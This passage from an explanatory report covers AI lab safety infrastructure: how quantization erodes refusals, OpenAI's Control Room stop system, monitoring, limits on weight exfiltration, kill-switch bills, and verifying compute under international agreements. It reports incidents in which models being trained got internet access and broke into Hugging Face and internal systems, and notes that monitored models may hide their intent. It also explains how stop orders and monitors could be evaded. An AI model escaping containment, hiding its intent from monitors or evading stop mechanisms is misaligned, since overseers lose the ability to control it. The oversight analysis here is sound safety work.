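Servers can also compress the key-value cache without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused 320 harmful requests. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate dropped from 73% to 13%. With an 8-bit cache, the refusal rates of six models fell by less than two points. The 8-bit result is reassuring for Cloudflare, whose *Smaller, faster, safer* describes plans to use 8-bit caches on more of its servers. Individual answers still changed with the 8-bit cache. Mixtral-8x7B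 answered 12 of the 120 requests it had previously refused and refused about eight that it had previously answered.

All these experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive. Even so, the direct evidence of an effect on safety behaviour is much stronger for compression than for the bugs at Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company published measurements of refusals before and after the bugs.

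### What a safety test covers

A safety result applies to one combination of weights, number formats, system prompt, filters and routing. Sometimes a provider switches models on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automatic monitors that look for suspicious hacking activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk ones to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. The precaution is sensible, but an outside researcher who tests GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability through the public service may partly be testing GPT-5.2. The result could be accurate for the protected service but underestimate what GPT-5.3-Codex could do if someone stole its weights.

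Providers change their systems too often to repeat every safety evaluation, and for many changes they don't need to. If an update shouldn't affect the model's calculations, engineers can run the old and new versions deterministically and check that the outputs match. If it does affect them, engineers can give both versions a few hundred dangerous requests and compare the two answers to each request, as Kaya did. With 400 prompts, the standard error was about two points. The requests should pass through the same router and filters as customers' requests, in many separate conversations, because sticky routing could otherwise keep the whole test on one server.

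A test of this size is useful only for fairly common behaviours. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand requests, a set of 400 prompts has a 67% chance of missing it. To detect such behaviour, developers need either far more prompts or prompts chosen because the original model nearly fails on them.

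## Tracking and stopping jobs across a research cluster

Tests can miss rare behaviour, so an operator also has to notice problems while a model is running and stop it quickly. The time this takes has three parts:

total time = time to detect + time to decide + time for output to cease.

A monitor that raises an alarm within seconds achieves little if nobody acts on it, or if engineers have to work out which of several thousand machines are running the job before they can stop it.

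### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically after the alert, but it kept going until staff ended it by hand.

| Event | Time since access began |
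|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | About 12 minutes |
| A member of staff acknowledges the alert | About 15 minutes |
| Staff stop the run | About 2 hours 42 minutes |

More than 90% of this time passed after a person had seen the alert. An instant alert would have saved only 12 minutes, so the detection system was not the main problem.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false. If the September alert was in this category, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the rule as if the run would stop automatically after 30 minutes, but OpenAI's wording leaves the pause to staff.

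OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with more work on alignment.

### How Control Room stops a job

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it connects every research job in which a model generates output, including sampling for reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. Two Chinese news reports, IT之家's *35秒内“叫停”失控的AI智能体，OpenAI部署“控制室”系统* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describe the steps:

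1. A researcher who launches a job requests a unique ID for it from Control Room.
2. The job attaches this ID to each request it sends to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job has permission to run.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or an automated monitor sends its ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
5. The engine refuses the job's next request.

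Every engine requests permission before it does any work, so a single order reaches a job on one server or on thousands without anyone having to find the machines running it.

The check runs in the inference engine, outside the researcher's own program. Researchers run experiments with many different programs, and some may have a faulty stop function or none at all. Control Room works in either case, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

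Job IDs also let the operator stop one job without stopping everything. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then had to review the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting.

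Recovery software such as ByteRobust could restart a stopped job under a new ID, undoing the stop. The operator can prevent this by making restarted jobs keep their old IDs.

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens in reply to one request, so refusing the next request would stop the job too late. To limit the total delay, the engine must either cut off answers in progress or recheck the job's permission while generating them.

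Stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily stop everything the job has started. A program that an agent launched on another machine may keep running without further instructions from the model, so operators also need to shut down the agent's working environment and revoke any passwords or keys it holds. A pretraining run would also continue, because it sends no requests to an inference engine, and the operator has to stop it through the scheduler. In reinforcement learning, the trainer soon runs out of new answers to train on once the samplers stop.

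### Why stopping takes up to 35 seconds

OpenAI says that Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which the system uses to avoid a new check for every request.

An example with assumed numbers shows why a cache helps. Suppose a company has 10,000 inference engines, each receiving 50 requests a second. Without a cache, the central service must answer

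10,000 × 50 = 500,000 checks a second.

Now suppose that each engine works on 100 jobs and reuses each permission for 30 seconds. It needs one check per job every 30 seconds, which gives

10,000 × 100 / 30 ≈ 33,000 checks a second.

The cache cuts the load by a factor of 15, but an engine that received permission just before a stop order may continue for another 30 seconds. Shorter times reduce this delay and increase the load:

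| How long an engine reuses a permission | Checks per second | Longest delay from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 500,000 | None |
| 5 seconds | 200,000 | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 100,000 | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 33,000 | 30 seconds |

The trade-off is less severe if an engine can check the status of all its jobs with one message. If each engine sent one message per second, the service would receive only 10,000 messages a second, and a stop order would take effect in about a second. The service could also send each stop order directly to all the engines, which would take 10,000 messages per order. But some of those messages might get lost, so the engines would still need to check with the service. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, so 35 seconds is probably not a fundamental limit.

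In 35 seconds, an AI agent writing at an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second can produce 1,750 tokens, enough for several commands. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and a group of that size would write 17.5 million tokens in the same time, compared with 4.5 billion in two and a half hours. Control Room would therefore have removed nearly all the delay in September if a person or an automated system had given the order promptly.

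### When an engine can't reach Control Room

A network fault can split a cluster into parts that can't communicate, which engineers call a partition. If the link between Control Room and a group of engines breaks, the engines can't check for new stop orders. They can keep working and risk running a job that someone has ordered stopped, or refuse requests and risk interrupting safe jobs.

A system that keeps working during a partition fails open, and one that refuses requests fails closed. Better software can make partitions rarer, but it can't remove the choice between the two. This is an instance of the CAP theorem, the general result that a distributed system can't guarantee during a partition both that every request gets a useful answer and that every answer reflects the latest information.

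OpenAI chose to fail closed for its frontier research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that engines refuse these jobs' requests if Control Room breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. This prevents an agent or intruder from avoiding a stop order by disabling the central service, which would work if the system failed open. However, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the company can halt all its frontier research by attacking that one service.

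Failing closed also keeps the time limit valid during a partition, as long as permissions expire. An engine with a 30-second permission stops within 30 seconds of losing contact, whether or not the stop order reaches it. The engine should count those 30 seconds from when it sent its request, because counting from when the reply arrives could let a slow network extend the permission.

Operators can set the time between checks separately from the time before a permission expires. Suppose engines check every second but may continue for 30 seconds on their last permission. A stop order then normally takes effect within about a second, and a 20-second network fault does not interrupt work. The 30-second limit applies only when an engine has lost contact. Shortening both times to one second would give a stronger guarantee, but any network fault longer than a second would halt work.

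If jobs fail closed, the time they lose depends mainly on how reliable the central service is. If it were unavailable 0.1% of the time, they would lose about 43 minutes a month. Large training jobs often lose several per cent of their time to ordinary faults, so this would be a modest addition.

Running several copies of the service makes outages rarer, but the copies must not give conflicting answers. With three copies, a common solution is to record each stop order on at least two and have each engine check at least two. Any two pairs share at least one copy, so the engine will find the order even if one copy has crashed. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which suggests some form of duplication.

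### What a dependable stop requires

A dependable stop requires complete coverage, a check outside the job's own code, refusal by default, and someone or something that gives the order.

A system for tracking and stopping jobs has to cover every engine that can load the model's weights. If these engines refuse requests without a valid ID, a researcher can't bypass the system by forgetting to register a job. But someone could still bypass it by copying the weights and running them with a different program, which might not require an ID. The operator therefore has to control who can read the weights and who can start programs on the accelerators.

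The check in the inference engine protects against faulty or missing code in a researcher's program, but less well against a model that can take over the machine running the engine. This concern is realistic because the models in the July incident compromised part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI has since put three layers between its research models and the internet: a restricted environment for each task, a virtual machine that separates the task from the underlying computer, and a barrier around the whole cluster. It also has groups of its strongest models try to break through them.

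Refusal by default now applies to all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. The evidence for this and for the 35-second limit comes from OpenAI's own descriptions of its system. The September incident is a reason to want stronger evidence, because OpenAI also expected that run to stop automatically. An operator can test the whole sequence by running a harmless job, triggering a false alert without warning the staff, and measuring the time until the job generates its last token. The results could go into the structured safety documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

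The September delay came mostly from the missing order. Under its August targets, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects suspicious activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A response that met both targets could still take an hour, and Control Room's 35 seconds would be about 1% of that time.

The remedy is to let the monitor stop the job automatically in clear cases. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now does this, and calls in its security staff, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In less certain cases, the best choice depends on the number of false alarms. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour, pausing a job on 10,000 of them for half an hour costs $15,000, which is a small price for preventing a serious incident. Ten false alarms a day would pause the job for five hours and cost $150,000, giving researchers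 a strong reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

A pause is easy to reverse because the job can continue from a checkpoint. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a security boundary, staff should therefore pause the job first and investigate afterwards. In September, the run continued while staff dealt with the alert.

### What monitoring covers and what it costs

An automatic stop also depends on which jobs the monitors watch. Before August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the reinforcement-learning runs and internal uses of frontier models that it considered most dangerous, and it acknowledges that it did not monitor all training runs and other jobs in which models used tools. In August it extended its monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which it thought might have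 critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools. IT之家 reports that each frontier reinforcement-learning job has its own monitor. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 and found gaps in its coverage.

The monitoring has several stages because examining everything thoroughly would be too expensive. Small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive actions or attempts to defeat safeguards.

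OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between jobs. The increase in a developer's total compute depends on how much of that total is monitored inference. If it were half, monitoring would add 10%, and if it were a tenth, only 2%. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the share it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute monitoring takes overall. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

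ByteDance's AEGIS adds less than 1% overhead, but it only has to compare numbers that should match. A behaviour monitor has to judge whether an action was acceptable, which often requires another large model.

Even full coverage wouldn't guarantee detection. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its actions, and OpenAI found that monitoring that reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent". The classifiers may help because they inspect internal activity instead of text, but OpenAI's description doesn't include figures for how many incidents either method misses.

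### Research clusters and customer services

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, use by staff and release to the public as separate stages with different safeguards. During research, the safeguards are mostly isolation and monitoring. In the later stages, the model's training becomes more important, as do filters on its requests and actions.

OpenAI gives three reasons for stricter controls in research. The models have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Experiments, such as the one with 10,000 agents, can also be larger than anything a customer would run. Finally, a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

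Research clusters are also harder to control than customer services, because researchers launch many kinds of jobs with their own programs. Customer requests normally pass through a few shared routers, where the operator can block a user or withdraw a model. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's customer services are more centralised and already had ways to take down a model and respond to emergencies. The 35-second limit applies to the research system.

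The right response to a partition may also differ between research jobs and deployed models. Stopping a research job for an hour wastes time on some accelerators, while stopping a widely used model could interrupt work at hospitals, banks and other companies that depend on it. An operator might reasonably keep serving ordinary customer requests during a short fault in the permission service, but refuse requests that involve dangerous tools. A model that might be trying to escape its operator's control should fail closed in both cases.

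Use by OpenAI's own staff falls between these cases. They work with a new model before its public release, when it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Stopping the model's output may still leave a lot to undo, because the model could already have changed code or sent messages. OpenAI monitors all frontier-model inference at this stage, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

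### Limiting what can leave the cluster

Stopping a job can't retrieve weights that someone has already copied to another computer. Operators can slow such a theft by limiting how much data may leave the cluster.

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB if each weight needs two bytes. If the cluster as a whole can send out only 20 MB a second, copying the model takes

2,000,000 MB / 20 MB per second = 100,000 seconds,

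or about 28 hours. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send the same file in 27 minutes. At the lower rate, a leak lasting as long as the September incident would move about 190 GB, less than a tenth of the model.

This limit would leave plenty of room for ordinary text. A million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, is only 4 MB a second. Images, video and backups need much more, so an operator would have to send them through separate, closely controlled channels.

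The limit must apply to all routes together, because a thief who can use ten connections, each with its own limit of 20 MB a second, needs less than three hours. A thief could also compress the model. A 4-bit copy takes up about 500 GB and could be sent out in seven hours at 20 MB a second, although it might be somewhat less capable than the original.

A patient thief could stay well below the limit on outbound traffic. At 1% of the permitted rate, copying 2 TB would take about 116 days. The operator would then need to notice a small but steady flow of unexplained data, or change the model before the copy is complete. The limit therefore gives the operator more time to detect the theft, but it can't replace monitoring.

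It also offers little protection against other kinds of harm. A password or a harmful command takes up only a few bytes, so it can leave almost instantly through any open connection. For research models, OpenAI tries to block all internet access. After the September incident, it added blocks in two independent layers, so a mistake in one should no longer be enough to give a model access.

### Kill-switch laws

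In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous AI system. Stan reports that it was still a bill in late September. Senator John Kennedy proposed an alternative, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked it that month.

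On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order directing officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to test it regularly. Such tests would be useful, since an automatic stop failed at OpenAI two days later.

The two bills differ mainly in who may give the order. An outside official could stop a system that a company wanted to keep running for commercial reasons. But the official would probably learn of a problem later than the company and know less about which jobs were involved. In September, OpenAI needed two and a half hours even with its own monitors and staff working on the problem. A legal power to order a shutdown would have saved time only if the order had arrived sooner and OpenAI had been able to carry it out.

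Experts cited by Stan also doubt that one switch would be enough. Companies run large models in data centres around the world, which they design to keep working when parts fail. A company may not control all the sites it uses. A system like Control Room can cover several sites if every engine checks for permission, but at sites the company doesn't control, it would need the owners to prevent anyone from running the model without that check. No central switch can reach every copy of a model with public weights.

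## Verifying from outside what a cluster has computed

An outsider who does not trust a cluster's operator needs evidence that is hard to fake, and can't rely on the operator's own descriptions, such as OpenAI's account of Control Room. The outsider might be a regulator enforcing a limit on training, or a government checking that another country is keeping to an agreement.

### Confirming what ran and ruling out everything else

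Inspectors can fairly easily check an operator's claim that it trained a certain model with certain code and data, because an honest operator has the records and a reason to hand them over. It is much harder to check a claim that the cluster has done no undeclared training, because the records can all be genuine and still leave out a job.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the negative claim into two parts. Inspectors must account for the use of every known data centre and establish that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. The paper concentrates on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, because methods based on sampling may not distinguish smaller amounts from noise. This leaves out some dangerous work, such as fine-tuning a finished model to remove its refusals, which can take far less computing power.

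The argument that inspectors could verify both kinds of claim has three premises, and each faces a serious objection:

1. Large training runs leave physical traces, such as heavy power use. However, the same amount of energy can pay for very different amounts of computation.
2. Inspectors can re-run parts of the declared work. However, an honest re-run may not match exactly, and any tolerance for differences gives a dishonest operator some room.
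3. Inspectors can account for all the chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. However, they can only count the chips they know about.

If all three premises hold, inspectors can show that too few chip-hours were left over for a large undeclared run.

### Re-running parts of a declared run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for checking only parts of a run. The operator saves a transcript containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. The operator then gives the inspectors a hash of the transcript, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents.

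The inspectors then choose segments between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, they load the first checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and compare their result W′ with the second checkpoint W. They accept the segment if

‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where ε allows for small numerical differences. They do this on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The inspectors learn whether the check succeeded without seeing the operator's weights or data.

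If a fraction f of the segments are false and the inspectors re-run k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Suppose 1% of the segments are false. Re-running 300 gives

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or a 95% chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run with 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the computation, and in one with 100,000 they repeat only 0.3%.

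Small frauds are much harder to catch. If 0.1% of the segments are false, the inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it. Re-running segments can therefore expose an operator who invented much of a run, but it could easily miss a few training steps on data that taught the model something harmful.

The formula also holds only if the inspectors recognise every false segment they re-run. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the 1% fraud with 300 checks falls to 78%. Shavit notes that researchers had already forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of this test, and that an operator might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. He left a provably secure test as an open problem.

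Operators could make forgery harder by submitting hashes of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows what weights will result. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run.

### When an honest re-run does not match

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who repeats a GPU's calculation on a CPU. Rounding can prevent the results from matching bit for bit even if the GPU was correct, so a mismatch alone does not prove fraud.

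Making the original run deterministic would remove this ambiguity. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is difficult in optimised training systems because the changes it requires can raise costs or alter the training. It compares gradients instead, and accepts differences within a limit based on normal numerical variation. ByteDance's deterministic training runs suggest that the cost can be low. However, inspectors would also have to reproduce the order in which thousands of GPUs combined their gradients, which is harder on a small trusted cluster.

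Small differences grow as training continues, so inspectors who accept approximate matches need a more generous tolerance for longer segments. Shorter segments allow a stricter test but require more checkpoints. Storing 10,000 checkpoints the size of BLOOM's, which are 2.3 TB each, would take up 23,000 TB.

Silent data corruption can make an honest operator look dishonest, because a healthy machine rerunning the affected step would get a different result. Before accusing anyone, inspectors should repeat the segment and find the first operation that differs, as SDCHunter does.

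### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running declared jobs confirms that work but does not detect jobs missing from the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how compute accounting could fill this gap. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and inspectors verify it, then calculate whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough to violate the agreement.

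A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, enough for about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives 10²⁵ operations as the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on a training run. If an agreement limited training runs to that level, inspectors would have to verify about 87% of the chip-hours to ensure that the rest could not exceed it. For a cluster of a million such chips, the share would be 99.87%. A fixed limit therefore becomes harder to verify as clusters grow, although training runs more slowly than the chips' peak speed, which leaves some margin.

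Re-running a job can confirm that it took place, but not that it kept the chips fully busy. A power meter outside the operator's control might reveal whether the chips did anything else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could rule out.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved. The inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could have produced at the higher cost. If the work actually ran at the lower cost, the difference could have paid for something else. The number of hidden operations H is therefore limited only by

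H ≤ [(r₂ − r₁) × D + E] / r₀,

where D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy they could each have used, E is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except computing, and r₀ is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The table shows the worst case as a share of the machine's capacity. Each row adds to what the inspectors know in the row above.

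| What the inspectors know | Hidden work they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work uses when re-run | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as a measured part of a language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range for other energy use | 0.059 |

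The first figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. These are upper limits that real workloads may never reach. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. So the true limit for a meter of this kind lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

For the 10,000-chip cluster, 0.41 of capacity would be about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the assumed limit. That comparison is rough, because the measurements come from single GPUs and the hidden operations were poorly suited to training a frontier model. If hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, the upper limit on it would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. But the lower figures in the table are hard to achieve. Re-running reduces the limit to 0.34 only if the inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which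 they have no practical way to measure from outside. Without it, the limit stays at about 1.

Inspectors could instead make spare chips less useful for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the links between small groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a very slow connection to the rest of the data centre. If that slow connection carried 10 MB a second, the group could still serve users 100,000 tokens a second, which takes only about 0.4 MB a second. But training a model with 100 billion weights across several groups would mean sending about 200 GB of gradients at every step, which would take more than five hours. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code. The main weakness is low-communication training, which exchanges updates only once in many steps.

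None of these calculations covers chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit proposes following every chip from the factory to its owner, which is feasible because few factories can produce chips with the necessary precision (fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023). Firmware would save a hash of the weights in each chip's memory about once every ten days, at random times. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a transcript that explains each hash.

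If an owner has 100,000 chips, checking about 770 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A run about 13 times as large would require only 60 checks, because it would involve more chips. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, which is fewer inspectors than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by then, many without the necessary security features.

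### Detecting training from a site's power use

A power meter may be better at detecting training than at measuring how much is taking place. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, they draw more power while computing and less while exchanging gradients, in a cycle that typically repeats about once a second. Serving users produces no such steady cycle, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

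In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power readings to test whether a meter at the entrance to a data centre could detect this rhythm. Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece, even if it slowly speeds up or slows down. Real runs drift this way because the slowest machine sets the pace.

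When the operator made no attempt to hide, the program detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

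The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding a run. Only one substantially reduced detection, and they tested two forms of it:

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows in which training went undetected | 55% | 73% |
| Runs detected within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute needed to train the model equally well | 267% | 93% |

The figures for a whole day come from a test that combines the evidence from successive windows, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Combining windows also protects honest operators from frequent false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate in each would produce about three false alarms a day. The extra cost of hiding a run gives operators a strong reason not to do it, but the measurement used a model with only 30 million weights, and the cost could be quite different for a frontier model.

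The biggest weakness is that the power readings are synthetic. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the serving part themselves and did not check it against a real data centre. Innocent work, such as processing a large collection of documents in regular batches, could trigger an alarm. If a site has equipment that smooths its power use to protect the grid, inspectors would need to put their meter between that equipment and the accelerators. If the operator is allowed to do some training, inspectors can't tell from the rhythm alone whether a run is larger than permitted.

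### Comparing a GPU's current with its declared work

Measurements closer to the chip can be more specific. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of the declared activities (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged any five-second window that looked different, so the experiment did not require examples of forbidden work.

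The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes among declared work. The monitor detected all 188 that the recording captured in full. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. Across five kinds of disguise, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. Classifiers in earlier studies, which learned from examples of training, detected as little as 43% when the training was disguised in ways those examples did not include.

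The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. It raised none during text generation, which lasted less than half an hour, too little data to rule out several false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, so inspectors would need a way to combine alarms from many chips.

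An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. When the GPU ran ordinary scientific-style calculations that nobody had declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Such a monitor suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything, but inspectors would still have to find out what caused each alarm.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. If they leave out a declared activity entirely, the problem is usually obvious. When idling was missing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. If the recordings include undeclared training, the monitor can learn to accept it and give no sign that anything is wrong. A calibration mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson used recordings of idling to set the alarm threshold but not to fit the model. This set the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, while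 raising no alarms on declared work.

Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with work they know to be undeclared. They should also record on several days, because with a short reference recording from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, so it doesn't show how many recordings would be needed for a company that serves many models.

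### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Even if an undeclared run goes unnoticed, its results are of limited use until they leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator stores the data.

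The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator supplies the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hash and that the declared work produces it. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The checks again depend on accurate replay.

A dishonest operator could try to hide messages in parts of the traffic that the records don't explain, such as the labels on each packet or the exact time it leaves. The device therefore replaces the labels that can vary freely and adjusts the timing, using unpredictable numbers that the two sides generate together so that neither can choose them.

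The stored data could be large. A chat service may add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends. At a million tokens a second, that comes to 17 TB a day, which the operator must keep for as long as the agreement requires.

The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a cable, so the operator can see everything the inspectors receive and confirm that it consists only of hashes. But both sides still have to trust the facility that replays the data, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has added another cable or a hidden transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues leave these physical checks to others. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Because the device sits at the edge of the data centre, undeclared training could still happen inside, but it would be difficult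 to take out something as large as the resulting weights.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Inspectors could learn much more if the hardware kept a reliable record of its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about them with a secret key. Processors in different machines could combine their records to confirm, for example, that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the model's weights or the exact number of operations.

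If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The processor could also enforce rules, such as stopping a training run that exceeds an agreed size. It might require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Permissions in OpenAI's research clusters expire in a similar way, but much sooner.

This arrangement requires a lot of trust in one component. Both sides must be confident that the processor's design has no hidden weakness, that factories built it as designed, and that even a government can't open the enclosure unnoticed. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and monitoring the supply chain. The parties also have to agree on who may change the rules, because whoever controls the updates could shut down another country's chips. Requiring several governments to approve each change would reduce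 that danger.

The technology is still far from ready. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most needed for international treaties were the least mature. The cheapest way to count operations on the chip is to use the performance counters that NVIDIA's H100 already has, but these are meant for debugging, and an operator could probably tamper with them. Purpose-built hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could develop in under two years and add to existing chips, avoiding the wait for operators to replace their hardware.

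Ansari argues that the enclosure doesn't need to be impossible to open, as long as inspectors can tell afterwards that someone has opened it. Nuclear inspections work similarly. Such an enclosure would be easier to build, but inspectors would have to visit regularly. Governments that wanted an agreement before the hardware was ready would depend even more on visits, during which inspectors would count chips and install cameras to make sure no chips left the building. Baker and colleagues add that programmes to protect whistleblowers need little new technology and could reveal both undeclared training and hidden data centres. These programmes work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

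## Training spread over distant sites

It is easiest to count chips and meter power when a training run fills one large building. Developers can also split a run among sites hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. How hard such a run is to oversee depends on who owns the sites.

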